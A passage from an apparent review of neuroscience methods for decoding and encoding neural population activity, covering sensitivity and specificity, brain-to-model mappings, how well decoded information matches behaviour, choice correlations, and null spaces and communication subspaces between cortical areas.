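With two neurons the difference is zero, which is consistent with least squares failing on XOR. Adding the third neuron, which fires only when both of the others do, makes the difference positive. The distances for two neurons also show that all four responses are distinct, so a nonlinear decoder could recover the label.

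Noise tends to make measured distances too large, because squaring turns errors in either direction into positive numbers. To avoid this, researchers can measure the difference between two responses twice, in separate sets of trials, and multiply the two results. If the true difference in a neuron's activity is zero and the measured differences are 0.4 and −0.3, the squares are 0.16 and 0.09, but the product is −0.12. Over many measurements, such products average to zero.

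*Representational models* shows that RSA depends on the same matrix G as encoding models with a penalty, so it is not an entirely separate kind of test. In the paper's simulations, the two methods identified the right model about equally often. A method that directly calculated the probability of the data under each model was more accurate, by at most about three percentage points.

Rotating the responses does not change the matrix G, so G does not describe how information is distributed across neurons. Distances are therefore linked to readout only for a reader that receives input from the whole population.

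### Sensitivity and specificity

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, explain why the two directions can give different answers about the same neurons. They distinguish two properties of a response r in relation to a feature s:

Sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

Specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

I is mutual information, and H is entropy, which measures how much a variable varies. Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the response's variability that carries information about the feature. Both terms have other meanings in medical testing. Researchers often use a decoder's performance to estimate sensitivity and an encoding model's performance to estimate specificity.

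Here are two extreme cases, in which all the patterns and all the animals are equally common:

| Feature and response | I(s; r) | H(s) | H(r) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog; four patterns for cats and four others for dogs | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 | 1/3 |
| Which of eight breeds; one pattern for the four small breeds and one for the four large | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1/3 | 1 |

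In the first case, a decoder can be perfect while an encoding model based only on category leaves most of the response unexplained. In the second, a decoder can often get the breed wrong even when the encoding model is perfect. If we only compare their scores, we may be comparing two different properties.

Low specificity also has several possible causes. In the first case, the four cat patterns might correspond to four poses, or they might be noise. Pohl and colleagues separate these possibilities with a further measure, invariance to another feature n:

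Invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Invariance to pose is 0 if pose determines which of the four patterns appears, and 1 if the patterns vary at random. Specificity is 1/3 in both cases.

Both kinds of model give only lower bounds on a population's sensitivity to a feature, because a model may be too simple to capture the real relationship. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are equally likely, so that the initial uncertainty is one bit, and a decoder that assigns probabilities to them has an average logarithmic loss of 0.4 bits on new trials. The population's sensitivity is then at least 0.6 bits, and a better decoder might show that it is higher. It is therefore risky to conclude that a population is more sensitive to one feature than to another just because a decoder does better on the first.

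In the XOR example, the label has one bit of entropy and the two neurons have two, so sensitivity is 1 and specificity is one half. Adding the third neuron changes neither value, because the first two determine its activity. But a linear decoder's estimate of sensitivity rises from 0 to 1. An encoding model that predicts each neuron from the label explains none of the variance of the first two neurons and a third of the variance of the third.

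Explicitness is thus separate from sensitivity and specificity, and researchers test for it only by restricting their models. Pohl and colleagues note that decoders have two uses. Researchers should prefer a flexible decoder, with precautions against overfitting, if they want to measure information, but they have reason to restrict it to a weighted sum if they want to model how the brain reads the activity. A linear decoder's score can't serve both purposes when the information might be in a nonlinear format.

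### How flexible should the mapping be?

Researchers now often take the features of their encoding models from artificial neural networks and rank the networks by how well they predict brain activity. The ranking depends on how flexible the mapping from network to brain is. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a range of mappings. In the strictest, used in ordinary RSA, the network's features must reproduce the distances between brain activity patterns without adjustment. In the most flexible, every voxel gets its own unrestricted weight for every feature. In between, a whole layer or group of features can share a single weight.

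A flexible linear mapping can make very different networks look equally good. Colin Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared 224 networks as models of human visual cortex. Networks with different architectures, or trained on different tasks, predicted its responses about equally well when other factors were the same. The training images made more difference. Perhaps those architectures and tasks all lead to brain-like features, but the mapping might also hide important differences between the networks.

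Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung (2023) tested whether such scores can identify the right model by replacing the brain with artificial networks whose design they knew. The scores varied with factors unrelated to the design, such as the choice of images, and had limited ability to identify broad features of the architecture. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a high score as evidence about the brain's architecture, because with a real brain they can't check their conclusion against a known design.

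The usual argument for a linear mapping is that accurate predictions can then be credited to the features being tested rather than to the mapping. A mapping that could compute complicated functions might recognise objects itself, so even raw pixels could predict activity in inferior temporal cortex. But in *Beyond linear regression* (2022), Anna Ivanova and colleagues argue that the division into linear and nonlinear mappings doesn't match researchers' goals, whether accurate prediction, interpretability or biological plausibility. They recommend measuring a mapping's complexity and choosing the level that suits the research goal.

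This seems right. A linear mapping from 4,096 features to one voxel has 4,096 weights, while a firing threshold adds a single parameter. Even if a network's features match the membrane potentials of real neurons exactly, a linear mapping from those features to the neurons' firing rates will still make errors. Adding the threshold would fix these errors without letting the mapping recognise any objects.

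In *Model-Brain Comparison using Inter-Animal Transforms*, Imran Thobani and colleagues (2025) proposed finding the strictest class of functions that can accurately predict one animal's responses from another's, and then allowing only that class when mapping between a network and an animal. Allowing a network less flexibility than two monkeys' brains need to match each other would be unfair, and allowing it more would be too generous.

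They also test the mapping in both directions, from model to brain and from brain to model. A network that contains everything in V1 plus many features that no brain computes could predict V1 very well, but V1 couldn't predict the extra features. They report that their method predicts activity accurately and still distinguishes brain areas, so a stricter mapping need not predict less accurately. However, the right class of functions may depend on the species, the brain area and the recording method, so researchers would need good data from several animals before they could score any model.

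### What neither direction can show

Sensitivity and specificity have the same numerator, so if one is above zero, the other is too. Switching from decoding to encoding therefore doesn't strengthen the basic claim that a response carries information about a feature. It also doesn't rule out that a feature the researcher never considered explains the result.

Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with the ripeness of apples. Suppose that of 100 apples, 40 are red and ripe, 40 are green and unripe, and 10 have each of the other two combinations. A brain area responds only to the colour red. A decoder can use its activity to tell whether an apple is ripe with 80% accuracy, and an encoding model based on ripeness explains 36% of the variance in its response. Both results seem to support a representation of ripeness. Testing the green apples alone would expose the mistake with either model, because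 the activity is the same whether or not a green apple is ripe. A researcher who doesn't think of colour may not run this test, and could be misled by both models.

Even a complete and correct encoding model doesn't describe how the rest of the brain uses an area's responses. Suppose two areas respond identically to every stimulus, but one sends its output to the areas that control movement, while the other merely receives a copy of the signal. Any encoding model or decoder will perform equally well on both, but only the first area can guide the animal's actions.

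Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a decoder can follow the direction of the brain's processing if it predicts the animal's behaviour instead of the stimulus. Such a decoder can be a hypothesis about how the rest of the brain uses the activity, and researchers can test it against the animal's mistakes.

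## Does the decoded information match behaviour?

If an animal uses a linear readout of some brain area to recognise objects, that readout should do badly wherever the animal does badly. Matching the animal's average accuracy is weak evidence, because adding or removing neurons can often make the averages match. Researchers therefore also compare performance on each task and each image, and mistakes on individual trials. Readouts of inferior temporal cortex match human performance across tasks very closely. Other studies have found decodable information that seems to have little effect on behaviour, and abilities that simple readouts don't explain.

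### Which tasks are hard

A common measure of performance is d′ ("d prime"), the difference between the average signals for two classes of stimuli, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. A d′ of 0 means chance performance. For someone who chooses between two equally common options without bias, a d′ of 2 means 84% correct, and a d′ of 5 means 99.4%.

Here is an invented example with three tests and readouts of two brain areas:

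| Test | People's d′ | Area X | Area Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars against other objects | 3 | 2.4 | 1 |
| One car against other cars | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| One face against other faces | 1 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |

Area Y matches human performance on average, but it does best on the test people find hardest. Area X scores a fifth below people on every test. If the neurons are similar and their noise is independent, d′ grows with the square root of their number, so about 1.6 times as many neurons would bring area X up to human level on all three tests. Adding more neurons of the same kind to area Y would raise all its scores by the same factor, so its pattern of scores would still not match people's.

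Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, compared decoded information with behaviour on 64 tests. They placed computer models of 64 objects on unrelated natural backgrounds to make 5,760 images. In the easiest images each object had a fixed view, while in the others its position, size and pose varied. The study showed 104 people images for 100 milliseconds each, and they then chose among eight answers. Some named the category, such as boat or fruit, and others picked out one of eight cars or one of eight faces. People's average d′ was 3.46 for categories, 1.49 for cars and 0.50 for faces.

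Two monkeys saw the same images while they fixated on a dot. The researchers recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. They showed each image at least 28 times and averaged the responses. They also tested the images' pixels, a simulated V1 and several sets of features from computer vision. In all, they compared 944 candidate readouts, which differed in the source of the activity, the time window, the number of sites and the method of fitting the weights.

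They fitted the weights to the correct labels, not to people's answers, so the fitting did not optimise agreement with people. They scored the readouts on new images and measured agreement as the rank correlation between a readout's 64 d′ values and people's. A typical individual had a correlation of 0.93 with the whole group, so a readout with a correlation near 0.93 would match the group about as well as a typical person does.

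With about 100 sites or more, a weighted sum of average IT firing rates between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared was statistically indistinguishable from an individual person. Readouts of V4, the simulated V1, the pixels and the computer vision features all failed this test.

V4 readouts beat people on some tests with fixed views and did much worse than people when the view varied, so adding sites could not make their pattern of performance match people's. Majaj and colleagues estimated that about 22,000 V4 sites would match people's typical d′ but still get the pattern wrong. In a separate comparison of 32 tests with every object at the centre, the correlation with people's performance was 0.87 for IT and −0.20 for V4. This suggests that the mismatch does not arise only because V4 neurons respond to smaller parts of the image and may miss an object that moves around.

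More elaborate readouts of IT did not measurably improve the match to human behaviour. The researchers tried dividing the time window into shorter pieces, keeping the noise that neurons shared on single trials, and restricting face tests to face-selective sites. These 64 tests don't rule out more elaborate codes, but they give no reason to prefer them to average firing rates.

### How many neurons would it take?

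To match people's level of performance as well as the pattern, Majaj and colleagues had to extrapolate beyond their recordings:

- The fitted curve reached human performance at 529 sites, with responses averaged over many presentations.
- Most sites picked up several neurons. Matching them with single neurons took about twice as many.
- People saw each image only once per trial. Making up for the loss of averaging took about 60 times as many neurons.

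Multiplying these gives 529 × 2 × 60, or about 60,000 neurons, a small share of the estimated 10 million that send signals out of IT. The 60,000 figure assumes about 40 training images per object and would change with the amount of training. It is less secure than the match in pattern, because noise shared between neurons could make the last step of the extrapolation too optimistic.

Sixty thousand inputs is far more than the thousands of synapses on a typical pyramidal neuron. Combining them all would take a second step, so one downstream neuron may not be able to compute the readout that best fits behaviour.

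The comparison also uses monkeys' neurons to predict human behaviour. Macaques and humans find similar images hard. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports a correlation of 0.77 between the two species' performance on individual images. Human results from two experimental settings correlated at 0.90, so macaques are a good but imperfect substitute for people.

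If the IT readout describes a real mechanism, it should also predict how behaviour changes when IT changes. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, combined an established readout of this kind with a model of how visual experience changes single IT neurons, and used the two to predict how people's recognition changes after viewing images without feedback. This use of the readout is more demanding because it has to predict the effects of learning as well as performance itself.

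### Which images are hard

Each of the 64 tests averages over many images, which can hide disagreements on individual images. Suppose people identify three photographs of a dog correctly 95%, 85% and 60% of the time, and a readout scores 60%, 85% and 95% on them. Both average 80%. If we subtract that average, people's scores become +15, +5 and −20, and the readout's become −20, +5 and +15. The readout matches people's average score for dogs but does worst on the photograph that people find easiest.

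Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) collected enough data to compare performance in this way in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*. They used 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. On each trial, a subject saw an image for 100 milliseconds and then chose between two objects. The main human data came from 1,472 people, who completed more than 900,000 trials. Five macaques did nearly the same task on tablets in their home cages. For the finest comparison, the researchers focused on 240 images, with an average of about 1,400 human trials each.

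They compared the primates with artificial neural networks trained to classify photographs. They got each network's choices by fitting a linear classifier to the activity in its second-to-last layer. The networks confused the same pairs of objects as people and monkeys did. But once the researchers subtracted each object's average score, every network they tested differed significantly from people in how its scores varied from image to image. Differences in the objects' size, position, pose or contrast did not explain this mismatch, and simple changes to the networks did not remove it.

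A linear readout of an artificial network can reproduce which objects people confuse while relying on different image features than people do. The same could be true of a readout of IT, which weakens the support that a match across tasks gives to any particular readout. The result from Rajalingham and colleagues shows that success on whole tasks doesn't establish that a readout would succeed on individual images. It doesn't show that IT readouts fail on individual images, because the study did not record from neurons.

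### Decodable information that behaviour doesn't follow

Mark Williams, Sabrina Dang and Nancy Kanwisher (2007) scanned people while they judged the category of a shape, and compared correct and incorrect trials. As Ritchie and colleagues describe the results, the shape's category could be decoded from lateral occipital cortex, a later visual area that responds to objects, only on correct trials. It could also be decoded from retinotopic cortex, the early visual areas that contain maps of the visual field, but decoding there did not depend in this way on whether the person was right.

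The natural interpretation is that people's answers depend on activity in lateral occipital cortex, and that the signal there sometimes fails even though retinotopic cortex still has the information. This suggests that the answers don't come directly from retinotopic cortex, though it may still contribute to them because it supplies much of the input to later visual areas. People may also pay less attention on the trials they get wrong, which could weaken the signal in lateral occipital cortex even if that signal doesn't determine the answer.

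Reaction times allow a finer comparison than right and wrong answers. If a linear readout resembles the brain's own decision process, people should respond faster when the population response is far from the boundary between the two classes. That distance is

|w·r + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The two-neuron readout from the first section had weights of 0.5 and −1 and gave totals of 1 for one response and −2 for another. Their distances from the boundary are 0.89 and 1.79, so people should be slower to judge the animal that produced the nearer one.

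In 2018 Tijl Grootswagers, Radoslaw Cichy and Thomas Carlson used this idea to search the visual system with fMRI. They could decode object category throughout visual cortex, but distance from the decoder's boundary predicted people's reaction times in only some regions, most strongly toward the front of the ventral temporal cortex. In the other regions, the objects nearest the boundary were not reliably the ones that people were slow to categorise.

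The largest gap between neurons and behaviour comes from mice. Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2021) recorded from up to 50,000 neurons at once in mouse visual cortex. A decoder could use activity in V1 to discriminate orientations about 0.35 degrees apart, a threshold almost 100 times smaller than the behavioural thresholds other researchers had measured in mice. If the neurons were equally informative and their noise were independent, the threshold would shrink with the square root of the number of neurons, so only about five of the 50,000 would be enough to match the mice.

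Stringer's team concluded that the mice's performance is limited by how later areas decode V1 activity, not by noise within V1. The decoder had many labelled examples to learn from, and a mouse may have no use for such fine discrimination, which makes the gap less surprising. But by the linear criterion, a difference of one degree is explicit in mouse V1, even though mice behave as if they can't see it, so we can't estimate what an animal can perceive from what a decoder can extract.

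### Abilities that the readout misses

Behaviour can also be better than a readout predicts. Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner (2022) made synthetic images that contained the same complex visual features as a photograph of an object, but rearranged. People easily picked out the photograph from among the synthetic images. The researchers built models to do the same task using fMRI responses from areas that respond selectively to categories such as faces. Those models couldn't identify the photograph, and neither could a model of macaque IT or artificial networks trained to classify photographs.

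The same models could predict people's performance at sorting images into categories, so noise was not the explanation. They may have succeeded at this because knowing which features are present is usually enough to categorise an object. A picture with fur, whiskers and pointed ears probably shows a cat, however those features are arranged. A readout can therefore match people's performance at categorisation while missing how the parts fit together.

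Jagadeesh and Gardner also found that a readout fitted to a particular image recovered more of the natural arrangement. These areas therefore contained information about arrangement that specialised weights could read out, but the general comparison that had worked for categories could not. Whether this information counts as explicit depends on whether the brain has such weights for every object it can recognise, or can learn them quickly enough.

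### Do neurons predict individual choices?

The closest comparison is between a neuron's activity and the animal's choice on single trials. Suppose a monkey sees the same ambiguous stimulus many times, sometimes answering "left" and sometimes "right". If a neuron fires slightly more on the trials when the monkey answers "right", its activity might be contributing to the choice. If the stimulus varied between trials, the activity and the choice could be correlated simply because both depend on the stimulus.

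Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, define the choice correlation of neuron k as

Ck = Corr(rk, ŝ | s)

Here rk is the neuron's response, ŝ is the animal's estimate of the stimulus, and s is the actual stimulus, which stays fixed. Many experiments record a yes-or-no answer instead of an estimate and use a closely related measure called choice probability.

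Shared noise makes a choice correlation hard to interpret. Suppose the animal's estimate is the average of 100 similar neurons, and another neuron responds in the same way but has no effect on the estimate. Their choice correlations are:

| Neuron | Independent noise | Noise correlation of 0.1 between neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 100 in the average | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| The neuron with no effect | 0 | 0.30 |

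With independent noise, only the neurons that affect the estimate are correlated with it. With weak shared noise, the neuron that has no effect is correlated with the estimate almost as strongly as the neurons that affect it, because its activity rises and falls with theirs. An experimenter who recorded only this neuron could easily conclude that the animal was using it.

Areas involved in the decision also send feedback to sensory areas, so a neuron's activity may change because the animal is leaning towards an answer. In 2009 Hendrikje Nienborg and Bruce Cumming studied V2 neurons while monkeys judged depth. The stimulus had less influence on the choice later in the trial, but the correlation between the neurons' activity and the choice did not weaken accordingly. It should have weakened if it came only from the neurons' influence on the decision. Part of it therefore probably came from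 feedback.

### Testing for an efficient readout

Although choice correlations can't easily identify which neurons an animal uses, they can test how well it uses the population as a whole. If the best possible linear readout determines the choice, then

Ck = d′k / d′

where d′k measures how well neuron k alone distinguishes the stimuli and d′ measures how well the animal does. If the animal has a d′ of 2 and a neuron has a d′ of 0.5, the neuron's choice correlation should be 0.25.

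The rule follows from the best weights. Let f list the change in each neuron's average response between two similar stimuli, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise. The best weights are w = Σ⁻¹f, up to a scale factor. The neurons' covariances with the weighted sum are Σw = f, so neuron k's covariance with it is fk. The variance of the sum is fᵀΣ⁻¹f = d′², so its standard deviation is d′. Dividing fk by d′ and by neuron k's standard deviation, σk, gives a correlation of fk/(σk d′), which equals d′k/d′ because fk/σk is d′k.

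Researchers can therefore test the rule by recording neurons one at a time, without measuring the whole population's noise. Yang and colleagues note that earlier recordings from the vestibular system, which senses movement and balance, were consistent with near-optimal linear readout. But in the example with shared noise, the rule predicts 0.33 for all 101 neurons, and the value for the neuron with no effect is within 0.03 of that. A good fit is evidence that the animal uses the available information efficiently, but not that it uses the particular neurons recorded.

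Yang and colleagues extend the rule to information that a linear readout can't extract. Suppose two neurons tend to rise and fall together for stimulus A and in opposite directions for stimulus B, while their average rates stay the same. Neither neuron's activity would be correlated with the animal's choices, even if the animal relied on both. The product of their deviations from the mean is, on average, positive for A and negative for B, so it should be correlated with the choices. For any such nonlinear quantity R, an optimal readout gives CR = d′R / d′. Researchers don't need to know the exact nonlinear function the brain computes, as long as a weighted sum of the quantities they test can reproduce it.

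The researchers tested this on recordings from V1 in two monkeys. The monkeys judged whether a grating's orientation came from a narrow or a wide distribution with the same average. Gratings tilted far to the left and far to the right both suggest the wide distribution, so a weighted sum that estimates orientation is not enough for this judgement. Squaring the deviation from the average orientation removes the difference between left and right.

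The table shows how closely the measured choice correlations followed the predicted ones. For the last two columns, the researchers shuffled the data across trials to break the correlations that the varying orientations produced.

| Quantity calculated from V1 activity | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 | Monkey 1, shuffled | Monkey 2, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single responses | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
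| Squared deviations | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Products of two deviations | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The measured values were also close in size to the predicted ones, so Yang and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with near-optimal nonlinear decoding. Shuffling only the internal noise preserved the relationship. The useful nonlinear information therefore came from changes in the gratings rather than from noise inside the brain.

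This result makes the conclusion about V1 less certain. Even with the category held fixed, the gratings varied. A grating near the average orientation would change V1 activity and make the monkey more likely to answer "narrow", so V1 activity and the answer would be correlated even if the monkey's decision relied on another area with the same orientation information. The theory also assumes that signals travel only forward through the brain, so it doesn't solve the problem of feedback.

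An imperfect readout can also nearly satisfy the rule. When a few sensory inputs feed many cortical neurons, noise in those inputs limits every decoder, and several readouts may perform almost equally well. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret the slope between measured and predicted choice correlations as a measure of efficiency. A slope of 0.5 would mean that about half the variance in the animal's estimate comes from noise that no readout could remove, and the rest comes from a suboptimal readout.

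### Is predicting behaviour enough?

Ritchie and colleagues agree that a link with behaviour makes a decoding result more convincing, but they deny that the link shows what an area represents. Their main objection is that an area can carry information that is reliably related to what the brain uses, but in a format that later areas must transform before it can guide behaviour. They point to experiments in which activity in V1 predicted whether people perceived an illusion, or how expectations affected their performance. V1 influences later processing in these cases, but that doesn't mean it represents everything a decoder can predict from its activity.

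Marios Philiastides and Paul Sajda (2006) used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, while people judged stimuli of varying difficulty. They found no significant difference between people's accuracy and the accuracy of a decoder applied to their EEG. No neuron takes the voltage at a scalp electrode as input, but the decoder can match behaviour because that voltage depends on activity that the brain does use. For the same reason, a decoder could match behaviour when applied to a brain area whose activity accompanies the decision without contributing to it.

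To address this problem, Ritchie and colleagues propose connecting decoding to a psychological model of how people make the judgement. Psychologists have long described stimuli as points in a space where similar stimuli are close together. A person might categorise an animal by its distance in this space from a typical cat, from remembered examples of cats, or from a boundary between cats and dogs. Each model predicts particular choices and reaction times. If the distances between population responses also predict these choices and reaction times, the responses may have the format that the person's judgement relies on.

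Long Sha and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate how similar various animals and objects were, and compared the ratings with distances between fMRI responses. The brain responses that matched the ratings were best described by a single scale from less to more animate, rather than a sharp division between living and non-living things. In other experiments, Thomas Carlson and Brendan Ritchie found that people responded faster to objects whose brain responses were farther from the boundary of a linear readout.

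The reaction-time test adds to a test of accuracy because many readouts can separate cats from dogs, but fewer will also put the animals in the right order from easy to hard. Grootswagers and his colleagues showed that the reaction-time test can distinguish between brain areas when decoding accuracy can't. The test also gives researchers a reason to expect a relationship with behaviour before they look for one.

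But Ritchie and colleagues go too far when they say that successfully predicting behaviour makes it implausible for the information to be in the wrong format. An area that merely receives a copy of the activity that guides the decision would predict the same similarity ratings and reaction times. Distances also don't show how a signal is spread across neurons, which affects whether a neuron with only a few inputs can use it. And if people are slow to recognise blurry photographs, any area that responds weakly to them could predict their reaction times.

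A mismatch between decoded information and behaviour can be stronger evidence than a match. V4 readouts were better than people on some tests and worse on others, so Majaj and colleagues could reject the proposal that people's answers come from a simple weighted sum of V4 firing rates. IT readouts did match people's performance, which is consistent with the same proposal for IT, but also with every alternative that predicts the same 64 scores.

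## Which decodable signals reach the next brain area?

Activity in a sensory area can guide behaviour only if it changes activity elsewhere. A researcher's decoder can use any direction in response space, but the neurons that receive the area's output respond only to activity along some directions, depending on their synaptic weights. A signal can therefore be linearly decodable in one area and have no effect on the next. Recordings from motor and visual cortex suggest that this happens, though most of the evidence is correlational.

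### Output directions and the null space

Suppose that each neuron in a receiving area computes a weighted sum of the activity in a source area. The receiving area's population response is then

y = Wr

where r is the source area's population response and W has one row of weights for each receiving neuron. If a change v in the source activity satisfies Wv = 0, then W(r + v) = Wr, so the change has no effect on y. The set of all such changes is the null space of W. The directions at right angles to the null space are the output directions, and any change along them alters y.

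In the simplest case, one receiving neuron adds up the rates of two source neurons, so W = (1, 1):

| Picture | Rates of neurons 1 and 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dim | 8, 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Dog, dim | 4, 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Cat, bright | 12, 8 | 20 | 4 |
| Dog, bright | 8, 12 | 20 | −4 |

A readout with weights of 1 and −1 identifies the animal perfectly at either brightness. But the receiving neuron's total input depends only on brightness, so neither this neuron nor any later neuron that relies on it alone can tell the animals apart. A firing threshold doesn't help because it applies to the same total.

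Real weights are unlikely to cancel a signal exactly. With weights of 1 and 0.9, a dim picture of the cat gives a total of 11.6, and a dim picture of the dog gives 11.2. If the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 1, the best guess from it would be right 58% of the time. So in practice, a signal is in the null space if its effect on the receiving area is small compared with the noise.

A receiving area can have many neurons and still leave a large null space. Suppose three receiving neurons have weights of (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) on three source neurons. The third row of W is the sum of the other two, so only two rows are independent and W has a rank of 2. If the first source neuron's rate rises by 1 and the second's falls by 1, none of the three receiving neurons responds differently.

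### Preparing to move without moving

In a common experiment on how monkeys plan reaches, a monkey sees a target but has to keep its arm still until a signal to reach. During the wait, neurons in the primary motor cortex and the dorsal premotor cortex, just in front of it, change their activity depending on the direction of the coming reach. Both areas send output to the spinal cord, yet the muscles remain largely unaffected. The standard explanation was that this activity is a weaker version of movement activity and stays below some threshold.

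Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed that preparatory activity in motor cortex does not move the muscles because its effects on them cancel out. If two neurons excite a muscle equally, and one fires 5 spikes per second faster while the other fires 5 slower, the muscle's total input stays the same. The researchers identified the directions in response space that were related to muscle activity during movement, and found that preparatory activity mostly changed little along them. The same mechanism largely explained why preparatory activity is weaker in primary motor cortex than in dorsal premotor cortex.

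The planned reach is therefore decodable but has little immediate effect on the muscles. It may still matter for the movement, because activity in the null space can determine the area's output a moment later. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review of this research, describes such "output-null" activity as essential to the overall computation. In the two-neuron example, a change of (4, −4) leaves the sum unchanged. If connections within the source area then reverse the second neuron's change, the pattern becomes (4, 4) and the sum rises by 8. Starting from (−4, 4), the same reversal would lower the sum by 8.

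Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on *Cortical activity in the null space*, argued that this account of preparation appears to contradict some earlier results. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied a part of the frontal cortex that helps monkeys follow moving objects with their eyes. Preparatory changes in firing rate there predicted the eye movement, which they considered evidence against the null-space explanation. They proposed that the area's output controls how strongly visual motion drives the eyes. If the eye movement depends on this strength multiplied by the visual motion, preparatory activity won't move the eyes while nothing in view is moving, whatever its direction in response space. So the absence of movement alone doesn't show that preparatory activity is in a null space.

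### The dimensions of V1 that predict V2

In *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019) looked for output directions between V1 and V2. They recorded from both areas at once in three anaesthetised macaques while showing them gratings at eight orientations, 400 times each. They counted spikes in 100-millisecond windows and subtracted each neuron's average response to the grating. This left only the variation between repeated presentations, so the two areas could not be correlated just because both responded to the grating. Semedo's doctoral thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain* (2018), describes the work in detail.

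They used one group of V1 neurons to predict the activity of two other groups, one in V2 and one in V1. These target groups had the same number of neurons (between 15 and 31) and similar firing rates. An unrestricted linear regression predicted both about equally well.

To find out how many dimensions of V1 activity the predictions needed, Semedo and colleagues used reduced-rank regression, which limits the rank of the weight matrix W to m. Each target neuron's predicted activity is then a weighted sum of the same m signals, and each signal is a weighted sum of the source neurons' activity. With 100 source neurons and 22 target neurons, an unrestricted W has 2,200 weights, while a version with two signals needs only 2 × 100 + 22 × 2 = 244. They chose the smallest m whose predictions were within one standard error of the best. The 2025 tutorial *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*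 calls reduced-rank regression the most popular method for studying such channels between brain areas.

| Average across data sets | Target neurons in V1 | Target neurons in V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance predicted by unrestricted regression | 12.9% | 15.2% |
| Source dimensions needed | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Dimensions of the target group's own shared activity | 3.7 | 5.0 |

The researchers needed fewer dimensions of V1 activity to predict V2 neurons than to predict other V1 neurons, even though V2's activity was more complex. They called the dimensions that predicted V2 a communication subspace. After removing the activity along those dimensions, they could no longer predict V2, but they could still predict the other V1 neurons with 31% of the original accuracy. V1 neurons therefore share some activity that has no detectable linear relationship with the recorded V2 neurons.

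Several controls make simpler explanations less likely. The average for V2 was still 2.2 after the researchers removed the three V2 neurons easiest to predict. In sessions where the source neurons' receptive fields matched those of both target groups about equally well, the averages were 2.6 for V2 and 4.0 for V1. The predictive dimensions also differed from the largest shared fluctuations in V1, because it usually took more of those fluctuations than predictive dimensions to predict V2 equally well.

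Sparse projections from V1 to V2 do not seem to explain why few dimensions matter. When Semedo simulated a source area, the estimated number of dimensions was 15.6 if only 5% of its neurons projected to the next area and 15.2 if all of them did. A neuron with no projection can still help to predict activity in the next area if its activity varies with that of neurons that do project, so the fitted weights in W are not estimates of individual synapses.

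Longer recordings would probably reveal more than 2.2 dimensions between V1 and V2, since the method found only about one dimension for either target group when it used 100 presentations of each grating instead of 400. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* presents a mathematical model that also has fewer dimensions between areas than within V1, and the number in the model also depends on how many neurons are sampled. The comparison between V1 and V2 is therefore more informative than either number alone.

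The result also doesn't directly show which facts about an image reach V2, because the analysis held the image constant. Semedo did find that the dimensions identified from these fluctuations could predict much of the response to the stimulus. But the dimensions changed somewhat with the grating's orientation. Dimensions from one orientation gave about 75% of the usual accuracy for a grating at right angles to it, which suggests that a single matrix W only approximates a nonlinear relationship.

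### Communication or common input?

Regression can find a communication subspace between two areas even when neither sends signals to the other. Suppose V1 and V2 have no connection, but a third area sends both of them the same fluctuating signal. Each neuron's activity is that signal plus independent noise with the same variance as the signal. The average of 100 V1 neurons, which is a single dimension of V1 activity, then predicts about half of the variance in each V2 neuron.

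A signal that reaches most of V1 should produce some of its largest shared fluctuations. When Semedo compared V1 neurons with V2 neurons that responded to a different part of the visual field, one dimension of V1 activity was usually enough to predict V2 activity, and it matched the largest fluctuation in V1. Input common to both areas could easily explain that match. It explains the main result less well, because the dimensions that best predicted V2 there differed from V1's largest fluctuations, though a more selective common input could still have contributed.

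The direction of influence is also uncertain, because V2 sends signals back to V1. Semedo found that V1 activity tended to lead V2 activity soon after the grating appeared and to follow it later. *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas* (Semedo, Jasper and colleagues, 2022) reports that the two directions use different activity patterns. A regression that combines all time windows can mix these patterns.

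Finally, the estimated null space applies only to the V2 neurons in the recording, which numbered 31 or fewer. Activity that doesn't predict their firing could still affect other neurons in V2 or elsewhere in the brain.

### Linear and nonlinear decoders across mouse cortex

Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, asked whether a linear readout is good enough for information that brain areas share. They reanalysed recordings of an average of about 3,600 neurons from up to eight areas of mouse cortex. The mice saw one of two stimuli, waited briefly, and then had to lick a spout for one stimulus and refrain for the other. They reduced each area's activity to a few dimensions and used linear and nonlinear decoders to identify the trial type.

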